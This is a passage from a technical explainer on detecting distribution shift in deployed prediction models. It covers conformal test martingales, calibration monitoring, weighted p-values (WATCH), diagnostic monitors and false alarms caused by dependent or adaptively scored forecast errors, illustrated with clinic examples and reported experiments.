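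This estimate is right on average however bad the synthetic labels are, because their bias appears in both groups and cancels. The monitor then uses the estimate in the same comparison of bounds as before. The resulting cap on false alarms requires a bounded loss, independent samples, and labelled and unlabelled patients from the same distribution, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions. If doctors order laboratory tests mainly for the sickest patients, the bias may not cancel, so the clinic has to choose at random whom to test.

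The gains so far are modest. In an image experiment with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise until the running risk passed the tolerated level at about step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while a monitor that used only the labelled images raised one at step 800. A monitor that used no labels during deployment raised no alarm in the period they studied.

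In another experiment, a small language model answered questions, with harder ones added from step 200. The risk became too high at about step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The alarm came earlier, at about step 450 on average, when GPT-4.1 provided better synthetic labels and the weight on them was adjustable.

These monitors typically had a false alarm allowance of 25%, much looser than the 1% in the clinic examples. A stricter allowance would lengthen all the delays. Synthetic labels can even slow the monitor down. The estimate adds and subtracts losses, so with full weight on the synthetic labels it can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the wider range loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that their method helps only if the synthetic labels reduce the variance enough to make up for this.

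### Monitoring with no new labels

Some clinics may get no outcomes during deployment. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a secondary model to predict the main model's error from the inputs. Its predictions can be inaccurate as long as it gives higher values to most of the patients for whom the main model makes large errors.

The method uses labelled calibration records to choose two cutoffs. One defines a large error, and the other determines which patients the secondary model flags. Among the pairs of cutoffs for which no more than 20% of flagged patients have small errors, the method selects the pair that flags the greatest share of patients with large errors.

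Suppose 15% of calibration patients have a large error. The secondary model flags 12% of all patients, made up of 10% with large errors and 2% flagged wrongly. During deployment, it flags 25%. If the wrongly flagged patients still make up at most 2% of the total, at least 23% of live patients have a large error. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error and compares the result with an upper bound on the original 15%, plus the tolerance.

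The calculation assumes that wrongly flagged patients do not become more common. A group of unusual patients whom the main model handles well could violate this assumption and cause a false alarm. In the experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held in only about half of cases. When it failed, the increase in wrongly flagged patients was often below one percentage point, and they argue that violations this small have little effect. But without labels, the clinic can't check whether its own violation is small.

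The monitor also can't detect a pure concept shift. For example, if the laboratory adopts a more sensitive assay while the patients' records stay the same, the secondary model keeps flagging the same share of patients, even if the main model's error rate changes.

Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four tabular datasets by withholding certain groups from training and gradually reintroducing them. They counted a shift as harmful if the same kind of test, run on the true errors, raised an alarm. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The figures were 67% and 41% for a monitor that averaged the predicted errors. The method worked even though the secondary models predicted the errors poorly, explaining only about 10% to 26% of the variation.

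Natural shifts were harder to detect. For each US state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. They then applied it to other states and to data from 2014 to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 1.9% false alarms, while the average of predicted errors detected 1%. A clinic using a monitor like this could put some trust in an alarm but much less in the absence of one.

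These results come from a more sensitive variant of the test. In the clinic example, it would compare the 23% with the 10% of calibration patients who were flagged and had large errors, instead of with all 15%. This makes alarms easier to trigger, but an alarm no longer implies that large errors have become more common, because the secondary model may only have become better at recognising them.

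### Monitoring calibration

A model can become less trustworthy even if its accuracy stays the same. For example, the temperature model might predict a normal distribution with a mean of 38.0 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.4. If its standard deviations become too small, its best guesses may be just as accurate as before, but it will be overconfident about them.

PITMonitor, the method Farran proposes for detecting such changes, uses the probability integral transform (PIT) as its score, which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. A reading of 38.4 is one standard deviation above the mean, so its PIT is about 0.84. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Overconfident forecasts produce too many PITs near 0 and 1, and forecasts that are systematically too low produce too many near 1.

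PITMonitor converts the PITs to conformal p-values and, like the plug-in martingale, bets on their estimated density, which it estimates with a histogram. In Farran's experiments, the histogram has 100 bins that each start with a count of one. The payoff for a new p-value is 100 times its bin's share of the total count.

To allow for a shift at an unknown time, PITMonitor doesn't bet all its money from the start. Before observation t it adds 1/(t(t + 1)) of a dollar to the game, so its wealth follows the recursion

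Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))), with M₀ = 0,

where eₜ is the payoff. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic has the same form but adds a whole dollar each time. PITMonitor's contributions add up to one dollar over an endless stream, so Ville's inequality still caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The price is lower sensitivity to late shifts. The contribution just before observation 2,501 is only about one six-millionth of a dollar.

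Farran compared PITMonitor with seven conventional drift detectors on FriedmanDrift, a simulated regression problem. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before the shift and 2,500 after. The shift was abrupt and global, gradual and global, or local, in which case it affected part of the input space and expanded in three stages. PITMonitor had a false alarm cap of 5%. The table gives the share of streams in which each detector raised its first alarm after the shift, followed by the mean delay.

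| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt global shift | Gradual global shift | Expanding local shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 9.4%, 15 | 9.4%, 46 | 9.4%, 586 |
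| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7%, 344 | 8.7%, 562 | 1.6%, 1,759 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

PITMonitor and ADWIN both detected the shift in every stream where they hadn't already raised a false alarm, but ADWIN raised fewer false alarms and detected the shift much sooner. The reason to prefer PITMonitor is its guarantee, which limits false alarms however long the stream runs. ADWIN has no such limit, and its 0.9% false alarm rate was measured over only 2,500 observations without a shift, on one simulated problem.

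The other detectors did poorly partly because of how they were tested. Farran ran them all with their default settings, and tuning might have removed many of their false alarms. Four of them (DDM, EDDM and the two versions of HDDM) are designed for a record of right and wrong answers, so he counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded the median error on the training data.

On the local shift, PITMonitor needed 1,919 observations on average to raise an alarm, so it typically did so after the last of the three expansions. At first only a small part of the input space had changed, and most PITs looked the same. Contamination weakened the signal further. A clinic whose model fails only for a small group of patients could face a similar delay.

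PITMonitor still tests for change, so it may raise an alarm because calibration has improved. After an alarm, the clinic can look at the histogram of PITs to see whether calibration has improved or worsened, but Farran leaves automating this check to future work.

A risk test can follow calibration more directly by using the Brier score as its loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Podkopaev and Ramdas give its expected value as

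calibration error − sharpness + variance of the outcome,

where sharpness measures how much the true probability of the outcome varies between patients with different forecasts. The last term means that a rise in the Brier score needn't indicate worse calibration. If the share of patients with influenza rises from 5% to 20%, the variance of the outcome rises from 0.0475 to 0.16. Unless sharpness rises as much, the Brier score of a perfectly calibrated model goes up, and the alarm then reflects a harder prediction problem that recalibration can't fix.

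### Evidence from live systems

None of these experiments monitored a deployed model. The researchers used simulated streams or recorded data, and usually created the shift themselves. Leest and colleagues also simulated the faults they added to public datasets. The results therefore show how quickly the monitors react to known shifts, but not how often an alarm in a working clinic would mean that patients were getting worse predictions.

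## Can the monitor tell what kind of shift occurred?

High wealth shows that the p-values are no longer uniform, but this can have unrelated causes. Suppose the temperature model's errors grow. The nurses may have a faulty thermometer, which the clinic should replace. Or a care home may have opened nearby, and the model may predict older patients less well, so the clinic needs to retrain it with more older patients in the data. If the errors grow in the same way in both cases, the ranks, bets and wealth will also behave the same way. The clinic can narrow down the cause by running several monitors that rank different things, because a shift may affect only some of them.

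### Ranking patients against others with the same result

Vovk develops this idea for classification problems in which the label causes the rest of the record, as a disease causes symptoms. Here he uses "concept shift" to mean a change in the distribution of x given y, not of y given x, as when a new strain of influenza causes different symptoms. A label shift still means that the disease becomes more or less common.

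To look for concept shift alone, the clinic ranks each new score only among patients with the same laboratory result:

pₙ = (number of same-label scores below the new one + θₙ × number of same-label scores equal to it) / (number of observations with that label).

Suppose eight patients without influenza have errors below 0.3, and three patients with influenza have errors of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The next patient has influenza and an error of 0.8. As before, the counts include the new patient. With θ = 0.5, the ordinary p-value is 10.5/12, or about 0.88, while the label-conditional p-value is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. In winter, a run of influenza patients would push the ordinary p-values up even if the disease looked the same as before, but the label-conditional p-values would stay uniform.

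Label-conditional p-values are independent and uniform whenever the data are label-conditional exchangeable, meaning that swapping patients with the same label doesn't change the joint distribution. The labels can follow any pattern. In Vovk's example of a handwritten letter in English, "q" is almost always followed by "u", but the shapes of the successive "a"s may well be exchangeable. A gambler who bets on label-conditional p-values therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting capital if only the mix of labels changes.

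For label shift, Vovk gives all observations with the same label the same score, such as their average score. He then ranks each observation's score against the whole sequence as usual.

### When the two wealths may be multiplied

The product of two test martingales usually isn't a test martingale. If two gamblers both make the bet 0.5 + p on the same p-value, the product of their payoffs averages 13/12 instead of 1. Vovk proves that the label-shift and concept-shift wealths may be multiplied under these conditions:

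- The complete observations are exchangeable if nothing has changed.
- The scores behind the label-conditional p-values treat all observations symmetrically, whatever their labels.
- The scores behind the label p-values depend on an observation only through its label.
- The two monitors use independent random numbers.

The proof again works backwards from an unordered collection of n observations. The newest observation is equally likely to be any of them, so the label p-value is uniform. Once we learn the newest label, the newest observation is equally likely to be any observation with that label. The label-conditional p-value is therefore uniform whatever the label p-value was, and a bet on it is still fair. The logarithm of the product of the two wealths is the sum of their logarithms, which splits the evidence against exchangeability into a part for label shift and a part for concept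 shift.

Vovk tried this on the USPS digits. His score was again a ratio between an image's distances to the nearest image of a different digit and the nearest image of the same digit. The concept-shift wealth began to grow only over the last 2,007 images, originally a separate test set, and ended at about 10¹⁰. The label-shift wealth ended higher than the ordinary martingale, which had passed 10¹⁸. He concluded that label shift alone could explain the departure from exchangeability.

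That conclusion depends on the score. When Vovk used only the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, the evidence for concept shift grew much larger and the evidence for label shift shrank. Multiplying the label-shift wealth from the original score by the concept-shift wealth from the new one gave 5.16 × 10⁴³. Vovk chose this combination after seeing the results, and he admits that he used one seed throughout, ignoring the condition that the random numbers be independent. Neither problem could plausibly account for a number this large, but how much of the evidence belongs to each kind of shift is much less certain than the total.

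A pure label shift has at most a 1% chance of triggering the concept-shift monitor at a threshold of 100. The same limit isn't guaranteed for the label monitor under a pure concept shift if it uses Vovk's averaged scores, because new symptoms can change the averages. The clinic could avoid this by giving each label a fixed score in advance, so that the label monitor uses only the sequence of laboratory results.

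Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, looks for covariate shift by ranking a nearest-distance score against all the data, and for concept shift by ranking it within each label. Ranking against all the data also detects label shift, because when influenza becomes more common, more records show fever.

Vovk notes that any feature with finitely many values can take the place of the label. For example, the clinic could rank patients within age bands to ignore changes in the age mix. But with a continuous feature, every patient would form a separate group, and each p-value would equal the random number θ.

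When inputs are continuous, a better test can't remove this obstacle without some further assumption. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) shows this for tests of whether the distribution of y given x is the same in two samples. If x is continuous and such a test controls false alarms for every distribution, it detects real differences no more often than its permitted false alarm rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same limit for the related problem of testing conditional independence when the conditioning variable is continuous. If that variable is discrete, conditional independence is testable.

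### Weighted ranks

WATCH, the system of Prinster and colleagues, assumes that the change in the inputs is known. Suppose 20% of the calibration patients were over 65, and the care home raises that share to 60%. Older patients are now three times as common as before, and younger ones half as common. These factors, 3 and 0.5, are the values of the density ratio, a record's density among live patients divided by its density at calibration.

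WATCH gives each error a weight proportional to the patient's density ratio, so that the calibration set resembles the live population. The weights, including the new patient's, add up to 1. Counted from below, the weighted p-value is

p = (total weight of the scores below the new one) + θ × (total weight of the scores equal to it).

The table applies this to the five errors from the earlier temperature example. We now assume that, of those five patients, only the one with an error of 0.5 is over 65. A new patient, also over 65, has an error of 0.45.

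| Patients | Errors | Density ratio | Equal weight, each | New weight, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four younger | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/16 |
| One older | 0.5 | 3 | 1/6 | 6/16 |
| New, older | 0.45 | 3 | 1/6 | 6/16 |

With θ = 0.5, the ordinary p-value is 4.5/6 = 0.75, and the weighted p-value is 4/16 + 0.5 × 6/16, or about 0.44. The error looks large compared with the errors for mostly younger patients, but normal for the population the clinic now serves.

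In general, the correct weight for an observation is the probability that it is the newest one, given the unordered collection. Exchangeability makes these probabilities equal. After the care home opens, older patients are more likely than younger ones to be the newest observation.

Betting on weighted p-values tests a larger null hypothesis than exchangeability. This hypothesis allows the input distribution to change by exactly the density ratio in use, provided the distribution of y given x stays the same. An alarm is therefore evidence that the distribution of y given x has changed or that the density ratio is wrong. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) makes the same point about a two-sample test, and adds that failing to reject doesn't confirm either assumption.

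### How WATCH adapts and diagnoses

WATCH runs a monitor on the model's errors alongside a monitor on the inputs, which uses the nearest-distance score.

1. At first, the error monitor is an ordinary conformal test martingale with equal weights.
2. If the wealth of the input monitor passes a preset threshold, WATCH freezes the calibration set and trains a classifier to tell earlier inputs from new ones. The classifier's probabilities give the density ratio. With equal numbers of both, an input that has a 75% chance of being new has a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3.
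3. WATCH updates the ratio after every patient and uses it to weight both the p-values and the model's prediction intervals.
4. If the error monitor reaches its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm and uses the state of the input monitor to suggest a cause.

| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No shift detected |
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, handled by reweighting |
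| Low | High | Concept shift (a change in y given x) |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |

A diagnosis of concept shift relies on the input monitor staying low, but it could also stay low because its score is insensitive to a change in the inputs. The last row is ambiguous too. If a new strain arrives in the month that the care home opens, both monitors may respond, and the clinic would wrongly blame the patients' ages.

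Reweighting can't help with patients unlike any in the calibration set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that any input possible in deployment must also have been possible at calibration. If nobody in the calibration population was over 90, the density ratio for a 95-year-old is infinite. That patient gets all the weight and the p-value is again just θ, so the gambler learns nothing even from a huge error.

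WATCH has a special rule for such patients. If the model gives 90% prediction intervals, the weighted interval for a new patient whose weight is 10% or more includes every possible outcome, which makes it useless. WATCH then sets θ to 1 (counting from below), which gives the highest p-value possible for that patient's error. The new patient in the table has a weight of 37.5%, so the p-value would be 0.625. This rule deliberately makes the p-values too high, so the cap on false alarms doesn't apply, even if the density ratio is exact.

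### Results on tables and images

Prinster and colleagues first tested mild covariate shifts. They moved the medical expenditure data towards younger, better-educated people and the bike-sharing data towards colder, windier days. For the superconductor data, they shifted the mix along the main direction of variation. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm on all three datasets, including the medical one described earlier, but the weighted martingale did not. The reweighted prediction intervals also became narrower while still containing about 90% of outcomes.

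This tolerance didn't slow the detection of harmful concept shifts. On each of the three datasets, the weighted monitor's mean delay was within four observations of the ordinary monitor's.

Both monitors used the Composite Jumper, an average of five Simple Jumpers that redistribute between 0.01% and 100% of their capital at each step. The one that redistributes everything always splits its capital equally between bets on high and low p-values, so its capital never changes. The average therefore never falls below a fifth of its starting value of 1, and after a late shift it has to grow at most 500-fold to reach 100.

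The next table shows results on corrupted images, averaged over 10 runs and all types of corruption. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10-C contains small photographs. Prinster and colleagues made the mild shifts by mixing clean images with lightly corrupted ones. Each cell gives the weighted monitor's figure, then the ordinary monitor's.

| Images | Mean delay | Unnecessary alarms | Missed alarms |
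|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 156 / 285 | 7.3 / 25.4 | 2.9 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, level 1 | 188 / 177 | 12.2 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, level 3 | 164 / 175 | – | 3.8 / 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, level 5 | 130 / 170 | – | 0.9 / 1.2 |

Reweighting removed about two thirds of the unnecessary alarms but led to slightly more missed alarms in the two settings with mild shifts. However, the comparison favours WATCH because the researchers mixed some corrupted images into its validation data to improve the density ratio, which a clinic couldn't do unless it knew what shift to expect.

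They tested the diagnosis by applying a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift to the medical data. The two monitors' average paths over 200 runs followed the expected pattern in each case, but these averages don't show how often a single run would have led to the right diagnosis.

*What Changed?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, re-implemented WATCH and tested its speed on STAGGER, an artificial stream with abrupt changes in the labelling rule. WATCH's detection delays were 34 to 51 observations, and its input monitor identified covariate shifts within 55 to 103. The paper acknowledges that WATCH detects strong shifts much faster than monitors that compare blocks of data.

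### What the guarantee requires

The theorem behind WATCH guarantees that the weighted p-values are independent and uniform if the weights are exactly right and the data meet a condition called bag sufficiency. This condition allows the next observation to depend on the earlier observations, but not on their order. Data from independent patients always meet it.

The first four versions of the paper omitted the condition, and the fifth gives a counterexample. The first two values come from tossing a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third value is 1 after 0, 1 and 0 after 1, 0. If the first two values agree, the third comes from another toss. All the weights are correct and each weighted p-value is uniform, but whenever the second p-value is above ½, the bet 0.5 + p on the third multiplies the gambler's capital by 13/12 on average.

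The practical algorithm also calculates weights differently from the theorem. Exact weights would require considering every way of dividing the observations between the periods before and after the shift, and there are soon too many to compute. WATCH therefore compares each new patient only with the frozen calibration set. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the theorem applies directly only to the first patient after reweighting begins. Later p-values share the calibration set's bias, as in the naive monitor with a fixed reference set.

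They suggest drawing a new calibration set for every patient, or assuming that the existing one is large enough to match the true distribution perfectly. That assumption becomes part of the null hypothesis, so an unrepresentative calibration set could also cause an alarm. Reweighting makes this more likely. With the ratios 3 and 0.5, 1,000 calibration errors are only about as precise as 500 equally weighted ones. A false alarm would then typically come after about 4,600 patients instead of 9,200, by the earlier estimate for a fixed reference set. The medical experiment, with 3,000 test records, was too short to show this.

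All of this would apply even if the clinic knew the true density ratio. Estimating it online adds another source of error, particularly just after a shift, when the classifier has seen few new patients. A harmless shift may look harmful until the estimate improves.

The wrong type of classifier may never estimate the weights well. In a simulation by Prinster and colleagues, no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones. Logistic regression, which draws such a line, gave poor weights and caused an alarm, while a neural network adapted to the same shift without causing an alarm. Because the alarm came from the estimator, a clinic that responded by retraining its prediction model would not have fixed the cause.

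Separating the old and new inputs too well is also a problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a related system in which logistic regression separated them perfectly. Every calibration weight fell to the lowest permitted value, so the weights were all equal and the reweighting had no effect.

One remedy is to check the weights separately. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes a sequential test of whether a reweighting fixed in advance makes the calibration inputs resemble the live ones. If the clinic confirmed this first, a later alarm would be clearer evidence of a change in y given x. But the clinic would need a proposed ratio from an earlier period or another source before the test begins.

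### Finding the faulty part of a robot

Another approach is to monitor each stage of a system instead of each type of shift. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) do this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* for the simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline, and a controller steers using those estimates. One recency-prediction monitor tracks the images and another tracks the estimates. With a threshold of 100 for each, the chance that either ever raises a false alarm is at most 2%.

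A deteriorating camera was expected to change the images but not the estimates, and a new airport was expected to change the estimates. In 100 trials of each shift, the image monitor detected gradually increasing noise after an average of 14.9 iterations, and the estimate monitor detected a new airport after an average of 21.7. Conformal martingales based on nearest distances took an average of 38.1 iterations to detect the noise and 62.8 to detect the new airport.

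The diagnosis matters because the two problems have different remedies. The table shows the mean squared error of the network's estimates after each response. Before the shifts, the error was 0.17.

| Shift | No response | General retraining | Retraining weighted towards recent data | Replacing the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

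In simulated deployments of 1,000 iterations, a system that responded to alarms with the matching remedy had no crashes. A system that applied every remedy on a fixed schedule averaged 3.5 to 5.6 crashes, depending on the schedule and how often shifts occurred.

But each monitor also responded to the other's shift. In another experiment, camera noise triggered the image monitor after 15.5 iterations. It also triggered the estimate monitor after 26.2, presumably because noisy images lead to different estimates. A new airport triggered the estimate monitor first, after 16.4 iterations, and the image monitor after 22.7. The diagnosis therefore depends on which monitor raises an alarm first. The first alarm identified these two shifts correctly every time, but a third monitor, designed for changes in brightness, was first in only 89% of brightness shifts.

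Ville's inequality doesn't limit how often the alarms come in the wrong order. The order depends on how well each network learns its task, so improving one monitor could make the diagnosis worse. Hindy and colleagues also note that their shifts don't fit neatly into the categories of covariate, label and concept shift.

### Different causes, identical ranks

Vovk's method and WATCH can classify the same event differently. When influenza becomes more common in winter, Vovk's method treats this as a label shift, and the concept-shift monitor will probably not raise an alarm. In WATCH, the increase in patients with fever may trigger the input monitor. It may also trigger the error monitor, because a fever is now a stronger sign of influenza and reweighting the inputs can't correct for that. WATCH would then classify the event as an extreme covariate shift, even though every patient resembles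 some in the calibration set.

Some changes can't be detected from the ranks. Suppose the old thermometers read half a degree too low and their replacements read half a degree too high. If the spread of the signed errors is symmetric and the model predicts the true temperature, the absolute errors have the same distribution as before. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives mirror-image outcomes of this kind as an example of a concept shift that its test can't detect. A monitor of signed errors would easily detect the change in thermometers.

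A monitor can detect some other shifts without being able to distinguish their causes. Suppose the influenza model's error rate rises from 10% to 20%. A faulty assay might have doubled the rate for everyone, or half the patients might now come from a region with another strain, for which the model is wrong 30% of the time. If errors are independent in both cases, the sequences of right and wrong diagnoses have the same distribution, so no bet on their ranks can distinguish the two causes. An input monitor could help if the records showed where patients came from. If they don't, and the symptoms are similar, both changes look like a concept shift, and the clinic would have to retest stored samples with another assay to identify the cause.

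## What happens when errors are dependent or the model keeps learning?

The cap on false alarms holds only if the errors are equally likely to arrive in any order when nothing has changed. Many ordinary data streams do not meet this condition. For example, influenza returns every winter, patients from one outbreak resemble each other, and a forecast made at noon covers almost the same hours as one made at one o'clock.

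Suppose the influenza model is wrong about 10% of patients in summer and 20% in winter, every year. A clinic that calibrates in summer will have mostly correct diagnoses in its reference set when winter arrives. With a large reference set, a gambler who makes the best bet on the change typically turns 1 into 100 within about 104 winter patients. The alarm correctly rejects exchangeability, and predictions are worse than in summer, but the model is as good as it was last winter. A clinic that retrains at every alarm would retrain ahead of schedule each winter without any lasting change to justify it.

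The clinic can avoid this alarm by ranking winter patients only against earlier winter patients, much as Vovk ranks patients only against others with the same laboratory result. To do this, the clinic needs records from an earlier winter, and the errors within a season must still be exchangeable.

Errors may be dependent even when the process is stable. Suppose half of the temperature errors are large and half are small, and each error has an 80% chance of being the same kind as the last, because the same nurse takes several readings in a row. With a large reference set, a gambler can bet that the next p-value will fall in the same half of the range as the last one, multiplying her wealth by 1.6 if she is right and by 0.4 if she is wrong. This bet would be fair if the p-values were independent, but here her wealth grows by about 21% per patient and typically passes 100 after 24 patients.

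### Overlapping forecasts

Dependence can also come from the way a monitor computes its scores. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, study models that forecast the next 96 readings of a series, such as the oil temperature of an electrical transformer. The model issues a new forecast at every step. Once the readings are known, the monitor divides each of the 96 squared errors by its expected variance and adds up the results to get the score. The forecast at step 1 covers readings 1 to 96 and the forecast at step 2 covers readings 2 to 97, so consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 readings.

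Consider the best possible case, in which the forecasts are exactly right apart from independent noise. Let ξⱼ be the squared noise in reading j, divided by its variance. The score of forecast i is then

sᵢ = ξᵢ + ξᵢ₊₁ + … + ξᵢ₊₉₅.

For k below 96, the scores sᵢ and sᵢ₊ₖ have 96 − k terms in common, and their other terms are independent. If each term has variance v, the covariance of the two scores is (96 − k)v and each score has variance 96v. Their correlation is therefore

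(96 − k)v / (96v) = (96 − k)/96.

The correlation is about 0.99 between neighbouring scores and 0.5 between scores 48 steps apart, and scores at least 96 steps apart are independent. If the scores were exchangeable, every pair would have the same joint distribution, so they are not exchangeable, even though each score has the same distribution and nothing ever changes.

A gambler who bets on these overlapping scores wins many times from the same few readings. Suppose she divides her money among 19 power bets, as the monitor of Han and colleagues does. The bet with ε = 0.5 multiplies its stake by about 3.5 when the p-value is 0.98. Five such p-values at the start would bring her total to more than 20 times her starting money, even if the other 18 bets lost everything. If the p-values were independent, the chance of all five being that high would be about three in a billion. But one unusual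 reading raises up to 96 overlapping scores in a row, so long runs of high p-values are common.

Han and colleagues used simulated data to test the effect of overlapping labels. In one version, every forecast had its own independent noise. In the other, which was otherwise identical, all forecasts drew on a single series of readings, so their labels overlapped. They ran each version with a scorer that knew the true forecast and noise level, and again with a model that kept learning.

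Han and colleagues used two monitors with an alarm level of 20. Their live monitor ranks each score against only the last 250 scores and restarts its wealth at 1 after every alarm. This design has no proven cap on false alarms. For a formal comparison, they ran the standard martingale, with a growing reference set and no restarts. If the scores were exchangeable, it would cross 20 in at most 3 of 60 runs on average. The table gives the number of runs, out of 60, in which each monitor raised an alarm. The standard martingale has three figures because they repeated it with three sets of random numbers.

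| Scorer | Labels | Standard martingale | Live monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | Independent | 2, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Knows the truth | Overlapping | 59, 58, 59 | 60 |
| Keeps learning | Independent | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Keeps learning | Overlapping | 55, 55, 54 | 60 |

The result was much the same with heavier-tailed noise, correlated noise, and forecasts of 24 or 192 steps. Overlapping scores are provably not exchangeable, so the cap doesn't apply. Han and colleagues know how often the wealth then crosses 20 only from these simulations.

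### Alarms on real streams

Han and colleagues then used five public datasets: two series of transformer temperatures, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. They took three pretrained forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, and kept their parameters fixed. An adapter corrected the models' forecasts as new readings came in. For each of the 96 steps, it learned a slope and an intercept, and it also learned how noisy the readings were.

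The standard martingale crossed 20 in all 180 runs, whereas the expected number would have been at most 9 if the scores had been exchangeable. The runs aren't independent, because they all use the same five streams. Those streams may also have contained lasting changes, and some alarms may have been responses to them, so the simulations are better evidence that dependence alone can cause alarms.

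A stricter threshold barely helped. The wealth reached a million in all 90 runs where the adapter kept learning the noise level, and 100 million in 80 of them. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a threshold of 10,000 also raised too many false alarms, with a median of 320 when very roughly one to five would be expected on streams of this length.

The power bet with ε = 0.1 crossed 20 in only 5 of the 90 runs, but by 60% of the way through each run it could hardly have detected a real shift. It loses money on every p-value below about 0.92, so its wealth by then was less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰.

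The martingale raised alarms even without adaptation. When Han and colleagues scored the frozen models' own errors, it crossed the alarm threshold in all 45 runs. It still crossed in 39 runs after they divided each error by its recent typical size to remove slow changes in the noise level.

Overlapping labels weren't the only cause either. To reduce the overlap, Han and colleagues scored one randomly chosen step of each forecast, so that neighbouring scores rarely used the same reading. About two thirds of these sequences still crossed 20, though their peak wealth was much lower. The traffic data crossed in only 4 of 54 cases and the weather data in all 54.

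One reason is that errors in forecasts made several steps ahead are correlated even when the forecasts are good. An unexpected cold spell on Tuesday spoils the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday that the model made before Tuesday. For a typical step of the forecast, the frozen models' consecutive errors had a correlation between 0.72 and 0.98, depending on the stream. For forecasts of the next reading, the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.31.

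### Drift that the model creates itself

A model that keeps learning can cause an alarm even without overlapping labels. Han and colleagues simulated a stream with independent noise and no drift in its parameters. In all 60 runs, the live monitor raised its first alarm within 67 steps.

The adapter was still learning the noise level. Its estimate started too high and gradually fell. Because the score divides by this estimate, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, which the monitor could not distinguish from growing errors. When Han and colleagues held the estimate fixed, only 1 to 3 of 60 runs had an alarm. When they let the adapter learn for 2,000 steps before monitoring began, instead of 500, no runs had an alarm.

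Shuffling the stream at random didn't stop these alarms, although shuffled data are always exchangeable. The proof that conformal p-values are uniform requires both exchangeable data and a score function that ignores the order of the data. The adapter updates its estimate as data arrive, so its scores depend on the order even when the data are exchangeable.

Holding the noise estimate fixed didn't help on the real streams, where the live monitor still raised an alarm in all 45 runs. A longer warm-up is worthwhile, but it won't make a monitor valid if the forecast errors are dependent.

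### Shifts that the model hides

Adaptation can also remove the evidence of a real shift. Han and colleagues added a sustained change to the real streams and applied an e-detector, the kind of process behind the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, with a threshold of 400. Within 960 steps, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors, but in none when it used the adapter's errors. It raised no alarms on unaltered copies of the streams.

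The adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, but the frozen model's scores were still 14 to 17 times their earlier level after 2,000 steps.

An adapter is meant to absorb change. On four of the five streams, its error after the change was between 16% and 73% of the frozen model's when readings arrived with a realistic delay, but on the weather stream its error was between 2 and 323 times the frozen model's. If a monitor on the adapter's own errors raises no alarm, this shows at most that the errors resemble the adapter's earlier ones, which may have been large, and not that the adaptation has worked.

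### Responses that make the forecasts worse

In this system, an alarm changes the adapter's learning in three ways. The adapter quadruples its uncertainty about its corrections. For the next 50 steps, it also assumes that the right corrections change more quickly and uses a fixed rate for forgetting old data. That rate is faster than usual on four of the streams but slower on the weather stream.

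Han and colleagues first tested the adapter by giving it all 96 future readings as soon as it made a forecast, which is impossible in deployment. When the weather stream contained a disturbance of three time steps, the forecasts with the full response diverged for two of the three models in every run. A run counted as diverged if its average error exceeded 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast. Across all the streams, including versions with corrupted readings, 60 of 450 runs diverged. None diverged without the monitor, and only one did when they removed the reset from the response.

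With a realistic delay of 96 steps, only 2 of 450 runs diverged, but the response still reduced accuracy. The table gives the mean squared error on the uncorrupted weather stream, averaged over 20 runs for the adapter with a monitor.

| Forecasting model | Frozen | Adapter, no monitor | Adapter, full response | Adapter, response without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
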